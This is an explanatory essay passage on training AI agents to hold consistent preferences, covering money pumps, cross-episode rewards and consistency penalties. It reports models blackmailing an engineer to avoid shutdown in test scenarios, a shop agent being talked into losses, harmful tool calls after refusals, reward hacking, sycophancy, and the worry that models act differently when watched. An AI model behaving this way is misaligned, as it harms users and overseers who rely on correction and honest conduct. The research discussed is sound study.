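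The environments that researchers commonly use for this training penalize an agent that defeats its own efforts, but they test its preferences very little. In WebShop, which has 1.1 million products, the instruction describes what the customer wants. The agent earns its reward by matching that description, so its own preference between two pairs of shoes matters only when the description leaves the choice open. The goal in ALFWorld might be to heat an object and put it somewhere, while search tasks require finding an answer and coding tasks require passing tests. None of these tasks requires a trader who exploits cyclic preferences by selling the agent C to replace A, then B to replace C, then A to replace B.

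Such tasks can still make an agent's choices more consistent, because the same goal often makes the same action best. A coding agent that keeps switching between two libraries will fail more tests than one that settles on either. However, this pressure applies only to choices that affect the score, so if both libraries work equally well, the agent can use one in one task and the other in the next.

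Negotiation training comes closer to supplying that penalty, since the other side gains from the agent's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on six games that reward it for the value of the final deal. A negotiator that gives in too easily earns less, so the training penalizes some exploitable behaviour. But the reward comes from one deal, and a money pump requires several in a row, with the agent's purchases carried over from one to the next.

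A training environment that did penalize cycles would let the agent hold goods and money across many trades, pit it against traders who search for weaknesses, and score it on what it had at the end. The method allows this, but it is difficult to make the traders good enough to find a cycle and varied enough that the agent doesn't just learn to distrust one kind of offer.

### A shopkeeper that could not refuse

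Some agents already trade with people who look for weaknesses. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked over Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees.

The employees talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and it gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost and sold them at a loss. One employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. After some discussion, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

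Claudius's return to discounts resembles the professor's trades on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Each discount pleases the person who asked for it, and the loss shows up in the shop's accounts. But the customers only had to ask nicely, or exploit Claudius's ignorance of what its stock had cost, and did not need to find a preference cycle. This supports Bales's view that there are usually easier ways to take an agent's money than a money pump.

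The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, neither of which had been trained to run a shop. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by the end. Besides the stronger models, the changes included records that always showed the purchase price, better research tools and a rule that Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering.

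Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, which had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Some of the losses had therefore moved from discounts and giveaways to refunds and credits.

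Employees kept looking for weaknesses, such as by trying to buy gold bars below their market value. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, this fits with scoring each reply separately, because a generous answer can please a grader who never sees the accounts. Anthropic has suggested using reinforcement learning to reward sound business decisions, so that losses would lower the return.

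The project has since grown into AI-run stores and cafes, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). In a separate experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of Claude traded employees' belongings with one another. Each of the 69 participants had $100 to spend, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*. Markets like this one could supply the repeated trades that ordinary training lacks, if developers used the results as rewards.

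### Good conduct in chat, misconduct with tools

Training can also leave an agent behaving inconsistently between chat and tool use. Anthropic tested its models in fictional scenarios where an AI system could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 models sometimes did so despite their safety training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in that training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Such training had been enough for models that people used mostly for chat.

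In the earlier table model, the prompts with tools were rows that safety training hardly updated. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about misbehaving AI. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This is a form of framing dependence, because the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is acceptable.

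Training on scenarios much like the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15% when the examples just showed the right action. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the action, misconduct fell to about 3%. Training on chats in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice lowered it to around 1%, even though the model had no tools in these chats and no decision of its own to make.

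The last result counts against any simple claim that chat training cannot affect how agents behave. Something the model learned from giving advice evidently carried over to its actions through the shared weights. Adding tool definitions to ordinary safety chats also helped, even though the model never needed the tools. But the transfer depended heavily on the quality of the examples. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%. Anthropic later searched a wider range of simulated deployments and still found concerning behaviour.

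Other models show the same gap in how they handle harmful requests. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts, with and without tools. The models carried out up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. This gap is hard to justify, even if writing a refusal and declining to act are different options, because a request that is too dangerous to discuss is surely too dangerous to carry out.

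A model can even contradict itself within one turn. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls models made came in the same turn as a genuine written refusal. Because the whole inconsistency occurs within a single-turn episode, a grader who sees both the text and the tool call can penalize it directly, but one who reads only the text would reward the refusal.

The same work trained models to refuse in plain text and measured the effect on tool calls. Harmful calls fell by 19.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 61.5 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B. They also fell in Llama-3.2-3B, but that model then made only 80.7% of the calls it should have made for harmless requests. Each model was trained only once. Like Anthropic's results, these show that training in one setting sometimes carries over to the other, but a developer has to check whether it has.

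### What still falls outside the episode

When an episode is a whole run instead of a single reply, the objective can penalize inconsistencies between choices in the same run, but still not between choices that never occur in the same run. The objective is again a sum, now with one term for each starting point of a run. If the policy can set each of its choices freely, the mixed second derivative is therefore zero for two choices that never occur in the same run.

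Training therefore still doesn't penalize a money pump spread over three daily runs, like the professor's. Subtracting the fee from each day's score doesn't help if each day's scorer values the new item at more than the fee, because all three runs then earn a positive return.

Copies of an agent that work in parallel can cause the same loss in one evening. One copy of the database agent converts the files to speed up searches while another converts them back to save storage, and each succeeds at its own task. GRPO doesn't detect this conflict because it compares only the scores of its eight attempts, and each attempt runs in a separate environment, where it cannot undo another's work. A developer could score the copies' joint result as one episode, but would then have to work out which copy to penalize.

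Memory that outlasts the episode adds another problem. Claudius kept notes because the full history of the shop was too long for the model to read at once. Suppose it writes, "No more discount codes, whatever the reason." Writing the note takes a turn today and saves money next week. If the training episode ends today, the return includes the lost turn but not the savings, so training discourages writing the note, and an agent might learn not to use notes that could make it consistent.

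### When selection covers more than one episode

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied incentives of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, before language-model agents existed. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner acts as though the incentive did not exist. The benefit of the note is hidden from an algorithm that treats each episode separately.

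In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Suppose, for illustration, that cooperating loses the agent 1 point now and gains it 2 points in the next round. An agent that counts only the current round should never cooperate, since defecting always scores 1 point more in that round. Over ten rounds, though, always cooperating earns 8 points and always defecting earns none.

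The researchers set up their learners to maximize only the current round's reward. Ordinary algorithms mostly behaved as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Some learners now cooperated with their future selves, although the reward for each round had not changed. The outer loop compares learners after many rounds, so it favours those whose actions happened to increase reward in later rounds.

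Selection among versions of an agent can penalize an inconsistency that no single episode reveals. If a developer runs several versions of an AI shopkeeper for a month and builds the next model from the most profitable one, a version that abolishes and reinstates discounts every week is likely to lose. This selection is crude because it uses only one profit figure per version each month. It also penalizes only inconsistencies that cost money, so it would miss three contradictory answers in three unrelated chats.

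Krueger and colleagues worried about the opposite danger, that an outer loop would reveal an incentive the designers wanted hidden. In their simulation of a news recommender, population-based training led to faster and larger changes in users' interests, because users who had changed could be easier to predict. To prevent this, they moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. The experiments were small and used much simpler learners than today's agents, so they show that the effect can occur but not how strong it would be in a language model.

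### A reward that depends on earlier runs

Developers can also connect episodes on purpose. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, train agents that do not resist shutdown. An agent that prefers longer runs has a reason to resist, because shutdown shortens its run, so the researchers want an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths that still works well within whatever length it gets.

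Their reward, called DReST, covers a series of short runs in the same environment. It lowers the reward for a run each time the agent has already chosen that length in the series. Leaving out a scaling factor that depends only on the run's place in the series, the reward for a run is

$$\lambda^{n} \times u$$

where $u$ measures how well the agent did for a run of that length, $n$ counts the earlier runs of the same length, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1.

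Suppose there are two runs, two possible lengths, a perfect $u$ of 1 each time, and $\lambda = 0.9$. Choosing the same length twice earns 1.9 points, and choosing each length once earns 2. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of choosing the longer run, the expected total is

$$2 - 0.1\left[p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\right]$$

The mixed second derivative is −0.2, so the two runs now affect each other's gradients. If the agent cannot tell which run it is in, it has to use the same probability $p$ in both, and the total is highest at $p = 0.5$. Scoring each run separately could not favour $p = 0.5$, because with even a small bonus for longer runs, the best policy would always choose them unless a penalty prevented it. With no bonus, every value of $p$ would do equally well.

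In small grid worlds, Cullen and colleagues' agents learned to choose between the lengths almost evenly and to perform nearly as well as possible within each. By the behavioural definition, such an agent has no preference about length. The reward across runs has produced deliberate variation rather than consistency. With $\lambda$ above 1, the same formula would reward repeating a choice and push $p$ towards 0 or 1, depending on which length the agent already favoured.

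## Can inconsistency across prompts be penalized directly, and should it be?

Cullen and colleagues linked an agent's runs so that its choices would vary. Developers can also link prompts so that a model's answers agree, using a relational penalty like the one Pres and colleagues propose. Several groups have trained models this way, mostly on questions with correct answers.

### How the penalty couples two prompts

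Take two related prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let $\phi(y_1, y_2)$ measure how well a reply to one agrees with a reply to the other. The model draws the two replies independently, so the steps that gave the ordinary policy gradient now give

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\phi] = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(y_1, y_2)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_1) + \nabla \log \pi(y_2 \mid x_2)\big)\right]$$

Averaging over $y_2$ gives each reply to $x_1$ its own score. With baselines subtracted as before, the gradient becomes

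$$A_1(y_1) = \mathbb{E}_{y_2 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_2)}\left[\phi(y_1, y_2)\right], \qquad \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\phi] = \mathbb{E}\left[(A_1(y_1) - b_1)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_1)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(A_2(y_2) - b_2)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_2 \mid x_2)\right]$$

This is the single-turn gradient with agreement in place of the reward. Unlike the reward, $A_1$ depends on how the model currently answers $x_2$, so changing the answers to one prompt changes what training rewards on the other.

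Consider again the model that recommends beef with probability $p$ when the label reads "80% lean" and $q$ when it reads "20% fat". Let $\phi$ be −1 when the two recommendations differ and 0 when they match. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi] = -p(1-q) - q(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]}{\partial p} = 2q - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]}{\partial q} = 2p - 1$$

With $p = 0.73$ and $q = 0.27$, the slopes are −0.46 and +0.46, and the two probabilities move towards each other. The mixed second derivative is 2.

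The final values of $p$ and $q$ depend on whether their sum is above or below one. If $p$ is 0.80 and $q$ is 0.27, the sum is 1.07, so $q$ rises faster than $p$ falls, and the model eventually recommends beef under both labels. If the sum is below one, it eventually recommends chicken under both. The penalty strengthens whichever answer the model already gives more often across the two prompts, whether or not that answer is good.

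Pres and colleagues describe the joint update as a cooperative game in which each prompt is a player. They also mention the simpler option of holding the replies to one prompt fixed and updating only the replies to the other.

### Rewards for agreement between paraphrases

A bank's assistant might give different instructions to a customer who asks how to close a savings account and one who asks how to shut it down. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) addresses this problem in systems that search for documents before they answer. Its method, paraphrased set GRPO (PS-GRPO), takes $n$ paraphrases of a question and draws $g$ replies to each. The reward for reply $j$ to paraphrase $i$ is its average similarity to the replies to the other paraphrases:

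$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g} \sum_{u \neq i} \sum_{m=1}^{g} \mathrm{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um})$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the reply, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how many words or short phrases two replies share. Training used six paraphrases with four replies each. To save time, it compared each reply with only three others, each from a different paraphrase. As in ordinary GRPO, each reply's reward is judged relative to those of other replies to the same prompt, but here the reward is higher when the reply is more similar to replies to the other paraphrases.

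An experiment with Qwen2.5-3B on trivia questions separates the effect of this reward from the effect of rewarding correct answers. A second model judged whether the answers to paraphrases of a question were consistent.

| Reward | Consistent across paraphrases | Exactly correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 73.0% | 42.0% |
| Correctness only | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Agreement only | 79.0% | 51.5% |
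| Both | 81.8% | 60.0% |

The correctness reward, which scores each reply separately, improved consistency a little. The agreement reward improved it more and also made the answers more accurate, even though it doesn't use the correct answers. Results were more mixed on open-ended questions, where training used only the agreement reward. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B's consistency rose from 62.8% to 72.7% and its judged accuracy rose from 74% to 78%. On the other, its consistency rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, but its judged accuracy fell from 61% to 59%.

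The GRPO variant by Prabhune and colleagues pairs prompts that differ only in the user's stated gender and uses a much weaker measure of agreement. It rewards the two replies for having similar entropy, $H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$, where $p(v)$ is the share of the text made up of symbol $v$. Shuffling a reply's symbols doesn't change its entropy, so a model that recommended engineering to men and nursing to women could score well.

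Before training, the average entropy of job advice from a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women. After training, it was 4.56 for both. But neither the original difference for job advice ($p = 0.07$) nor the one for investment advice ($p = 0.16$) was statistically significant. The experiment also does not show that the recommendations themselves became more alike.

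### Checking a pair of answers

Sometimes a developer knows how two answers must be related without knowing either one. If a cup is to the left of a plate in a photograph, it is to the right of the plate in the mirror image. *The Art of Interrogation* (Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues, 2026) used such relations to train models that answer questions about images. The researchers mirrored or cropped the image, or they swapped the objects or reversed the relation in the question. A program then checked whether the two answers matched or differed as they should.

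The model gives eight answers to each version, and OT-GRPO pairs each answer to one version with an answer to the other so that as few pairs as possible agree. Suppose that for each version, six answers imply that the cup is on the left and two imply that it is on the right. OT-GRPO matches the two "right" answers to each version with "left" answers to the other. The remaining four pairs agree, and only the answers in those pairs earn a point. If the model guessed, its answers would agree in half of the pairs under random pairing but in only about 20% under this one, so it is harder to earn reward by luck.

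This consistency training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy across four kinds of spatial question from 63.4% to 76.8%. Training on correct answers raised it to 79.6%. In another experiment, which trained on all four kinds at once, Uscidda and colleagues flipped some of the correct answers to imitate labelling errors. With 20% of them flipped, training on these labels reached 82.6%, slightly below the 83.8% that consistency training reached without labels.

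### Copying the answer to another prompt

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, works in one direction. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, illustrate it with a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In a second version, the user suggests that the answer is 14, although it is 7. The model first answers the neutral version. Supervised training then makes it more likely to give the same reply $y$ to the version with the cue, by minimizing

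$$-\log \pi(y \mid x_{\mathrm{cue}}), \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{neutral}})$$

Activation consistency training (ACT), from Irpan and colleagues in 2025, trains the model to process the prompt with the cue as it processes the neutral one, by reducing the distance between its internal activations on the two prompts.

Both methods use the model's answer to the neutral prompt as the target, and nothing corrects that answer. This works well if the cue causes the mistake. If the model already answers the neutral prompt badly, the methods copy the bad answer.

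Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, apply a related idea to translations. Let $T$ translate prompts and replies into a second language, and suppose for simplicity that translation is exact. The reward for a reply is $w \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(T(y) \mid T(x))$, which is higher if the reference model would give the same reply in the other language. Together with the usual KL penalty, this leads to the optimal policy

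$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(T(y) \mid T(x))^{w}$$

Suppose the reference model gives answer A to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time in English and 40% of the time in Swahili. The odds of A are then 4 and 0.67. With $w = 1$ in both languages, the optimal odds are their product, 2.67, so the model gives answer A 73% of the time in either language. A developer who trusts the English answers more can set $w$ to 0.5 for English and 2 for Swahili. The model then gives answer A 77% of the time in English and 91% of the time in Swahili, so A is the more likely answer in both languages, but its probability still differs between them.

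This objective is pointwise because the reference model stays fixed, so the policy's Swahili answers during training don't affect the gradient for its English answers. Answers to the two prompts become consistent because the reward for each prompt was computed from the reference model's answers to the other. A developer can therefore penalize disagreement between prompts without coupling them during training, as long as the targets are chosen in advance.

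Liu and colleagues fit the policy to this optimum directly, much as DPO does for human preferences, and call the method direct consistency optimization (DCO). On general-knowledge questions in many languages, DCO raised Qwen2.5-14B's consistency score from 68.6 to 79.2. Its accuracy rose from 72.5% to 76.5% in English and from 58.1% to 67.7% in the other languages. Qwen3-14B's consistency score rose much less, from 76.1 to 78.8.

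They also compared DCO with DPO when both could use human-annotated answers. DCO improved consistency more in all five models in the main results, but the gains were close on Qwen2.5-14B, at 13.1 points for DCO and 12.3 for DPO. When questions have correct answers, training on those answers one at a time can evidently produce much of the consistency.

### Penalties from theorems about rational choice

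Each of these methods tests a relation that a developer picked. Andrews proposes penalties that cover every implication of a standard of rationality for a given set of answers. These penalties rest on representation theorems, which show that choices obey certain rules if and only if some set of beliefs or values could explain those choices.

The simplest penalty uses de Finetti's theorem on betting. A bettor chooses a stake $b_i$ on each event $i$ at the model's stated probability $p_i$. The penalty is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee when the stakes add up to at most one:

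$$L = \max_{b}\; \min_{\omega}\; \sum_i b_i\,\big(\mathbf{1}_i(\omega) - p_i\big), \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1$$

Here $\omega$ is the outcome, and $\mathbf{1}_i(\omega)$ is 1 if event $i$ happens and 0 otherwise. A negative stake means the bettor sells the model a ticket on the event instead of buying one.

Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain also 0.6. The bettor sells it one ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains and another that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. At its stated probabilities, the model pays 30 cents for each. It spends 60 cents and receives 50 whether or not it rains, so it loses 0.10 per unit staked. No other stakes guarantee the bettor more. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the bettor's stakes on rain and no rain, negative for tickets sold, with $|b_1| + |b_2| \le 1$. The bettor's profits in the two outcomes add up to $-0.2(b_1 + b_2)$, which is at most 0.2, so the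 smaller profit can't exceed 0.1.

For any two forecasts $p$ and $q$ of an event and its opposite, the same calculation gives a penalty of $L = |p + q - 1|/2$. Lowering either forecast reduces the penalty when they add up to more than one, and raising either reduces it when they add up to less. Whether training should raise or lower the rain forecast therefore depends on the other forecast. The penalty is zero for any pair that adds up to one, such as 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1, so it does not help the model learn how likely rain is.

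Andrews's second penalty concerns shopping. A developer gives the model a budget, varies the prices and looks for contradictions. For example:

| Day | Apple | Loaf | What the model buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $10 | $8 |

On each day the model could have bought the other day's basket and had $2 left, so its Monday choice suggests that it prefers Monday's basket, and its Tuesday choice suggests the opposite. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including cycles through any number of baskets. Afriat's theorem states that choices satisfy GARP if and only if a single utility function, under which more is better, explains all of them.

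To measure how serious a violation is, the test counts the other basket as affordable only if it costs at most some fraction $e$ of the money spent. Once $e$ drops below 0.8, the $8 baskets no longer count as affordable and the contradiction disappears. The critical cost efficiency index is the upper limit of the values of $e$ that avoid a violation. Here it is 0.8, so the penalty is 0.2. The index can miss violations in which two costs are exactly equal, but Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random makes this practically impossible.

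For a third penalty, the model divides money among investments that each pay out in a different state of the world. The penalty depends on whether one set of probabilities and one utility function, for an investor who does not seek risk, can explain all the choices. A model that ignores its own forecasts when it invests could pass the other two tests and fail this one.

Andrews does not report training a model with any of the three. The shopping penalty may have little to correct in simple cases, since an earlier study he cites found average indices above 0.997 for GPT-3.5 with two goods. He suggests that richer choices would be more revealing.

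| Proposal | What it compares | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|
| PS-GRPO | Replies to paraphrases | Yes |
| Prabhune and colleagues' GRPO | Entropy of replies to men and women | Yes |
| OT-GRPO | Answers about an image and an altered version | Yes |
| BCT and ACT | Prompts with and without a biasing cue | Yes |
| DCO | Replies in different languages | Yes |
| Andrews's three penalties | Forecasts, purchases and investments | No |
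| Pres and colleagues' general objective | Any related prompts | Not in their own paper, though it covers several methods above |

None of the trained methods penalizes a cycle across three choices. Uscidda and colleagues compare two answers at a time and list longer chains as future work. The shopping penalty would detect such a cycle if the choices were purchases.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

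Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital in several different wordings, and it answers Sydney 60% of the time and Canberra 40%. If a reply earns a point whenever it matches a randomly drawn reply to another wording, Sydney earns 0.6 on average and Canberra 0.4. Sydney's score is above the overall average of 0.52, so training makes the wrong answer more probable. If the model instead answers Canberra 40% of the time and three other cities 20% each, the overall average is 0.28 and Canberra becomes more probable. Rewarding agreement therefore tends to correct errors when they are scattered but entrench them when they are systematic.

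This helps explain why accuracy rose in the experiments. The image models were right more often than not before training, and *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* argues that invented answers are less likely than correct ones to recur across wordings and documents. But the checks cannot detect a mistake the model makes every time. A model that confused left and right in every image would pass all of Uscidda and colleagues' tests.

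A model can also easily achieve agreement by giving bland answers, such as "It depends on your circumstances", which fits almost any request for advice. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which is another reason to combine the penalty with ordinary rewards. PS-GRPO adds a correctness reward where correct answers exist and otherwise a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. Its developers also advise watching for replies whose wording becomes more similar while their judged accuracy or agreement in content falls.

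They did not see such a collapse. When they trained a model on one set of open-ended questions and tested it on another, then swapped the sets, the trained model was more consistent than the untrained one both times. Its accuracy matched the untrained model's in one case and was four points lower in the other.

Their fallback argument, that consistent wrong answers are better than inconsistent ones, is less convincing, because a user who asks twice and gets two different answers has a reason to check. The same paper warns that a consistently wrong system can appear more authoritative.

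### Consistency training on misaligned models

Africa and Mani tested whether consistency training makes bad behaviour worse. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 flawed models. Some models learned reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that contains the expected test results. Others showed emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that follows narrow training, such as training on risky financial advice. A third group relied on spurious correlations, which are misleading cues, such as a link between the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review and its rating. The fourth group was sycophantic and confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

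The researchers then applied seven consistency methods and measured the behaviour again. The table shows how often the behaviour decreased, and the average change in percentage points for BCT and ACT.

| Behaviour | All seven methods | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% of runs | 95% (−48.5) | 100% (−55.2) |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% (−17.5) | 95% (−17.2) |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | 70% (−13.2) | 30% (+9.5) |
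| Sycophancy | 25% | 35% (+10.0) | 10% (+18.8) |

Africa and Mani suggest that the methods suppress behaviour that changes easily with the prompt or the sampling and reinforce stable behaviour. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Their suggestion fits the beef example, in which the penalty strengthened the more common answer.

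Their controls complicate this explanation. Fine-tuning a model on one of its own replies to each prompt, without comparing or selecting replies, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training on the model's own output. The same control left sycophancy almost unchanged, which suggests that comparing or selecting replies does contribute to the increase in sycophancy.

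Only three of the seven methods compare answers across prompts: BCT, ACT and one that keeps answers that agree across output formats. The other four select, revise or grade replies to a single prompt. One of them picks the most probable of three replies. The overall column is therefore weak evidence about relational penalties. The run counts also imply that, when BCT and ACT are excluded, reward hacking fell in only about half of the runs.

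The rise in sycophancy is compatible with the purpose of BCT and ACT. Africa and Mani explain that Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary models, whose replies to neutral prompts were usually free of sycophancy. The deliberately sycophantic models were often sycophantic in those replies too, so the methods copied the sycophancy. Across the Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base models but hardly changed it in instruction-tuned ones.

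As another side effect, the average score on a separate test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Other kinds of fine-tuning might have done the same. Africa and Mani do not advise against consistency training, but they recommend removing sycophancy first and retesting the model for safety afterwards.

### Consistent values can still be bad

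A model that always prefers the cheapest medicine and one that always prefers the safest can both pass every consistency test. Andrews acknowledges that a model can satisfy all the axioms and still have terrible beliefs and goals, so he intends the penalties to accompany other training signals. He also sees the penalties' neutrality as an advantage, because if one utility function explains a model's choices, researchers can estimate it and decide whether they like it, which is impossible when no such function exists.

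That advantage applies to measurement, but it does not show that consistency makes a model safer. A model with harmful goals could pursue them more effectively if its choices stopped working against one another. Penalties based on utility functions could also create preferences where a developer wants none, such as between short and long runs in the work on shutdown.

Pres and colleagues also consider the worry that training a model to be consistent across many contexts might lead it to form a stable picture of itself, including of when it is being tested. It could then behave well under scrutiny and pursue other aims elsewhere. They reply that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately might report such aims, and that deception becomes harder to sustain as the consistency checks cover more situations. This reply is weaker if the model can tell which situations are checks, because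 it can then be consistent in those and behave differently in others.

### Differences that ought to remain

Some prompts look equivalent but call for different answers, as one of Africa and Mani's training pairs illustrates. The neutral prompt asks what to do with a small emergency fund. The other adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. They treat the addition as a biasing cue and train the model to give the same reply to both. But a user's attitude to risk is relevant to financial advice, even if a good adviser would still keep an emergency fund somewhere safe. A model that learned to ignore that attitude everywhere would give worse financial advice.

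Prabhune and colleagues accept that answers should vary when a relevant fact does. Medical advice may depend on whether someone is pregnant, and a tutor should adapt to what a student already knows. They reserve strict consistency for cases where the facts are the same, such as questions about warranty terms or company policies. Andrews similarly recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing consistency only within that role. He would still penalize a change caused by wording alone.

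Pres and colleagues also let $\phi$ require answers to differ. If two groups of users hold conflicting principles, $\phi$ can require that answers agree within each group and that neither group receives answers based on the other's values. They suggest that users state which group they belong to, so that the model does not infer it from protected characteristics.

These replies show that a relational penalty need not make all answers alike. But someone must still decide which prompts are equivalent, and automated methods can get this wrong. When PS-GRPO's developers had a model paraphrase factual questions without seeing the answers, it turned a question about a person's nationality into one about their ethnic background. On one dataset, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 37.0% on the original questions to 27.4% on paraphrases written this way, compared with 36.4% on paraphrases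 written with the required answer shown. Advice and questions of taste have no required answer to check the paraphrases against, so a penalty there could train the model to ignore a difference that matters.
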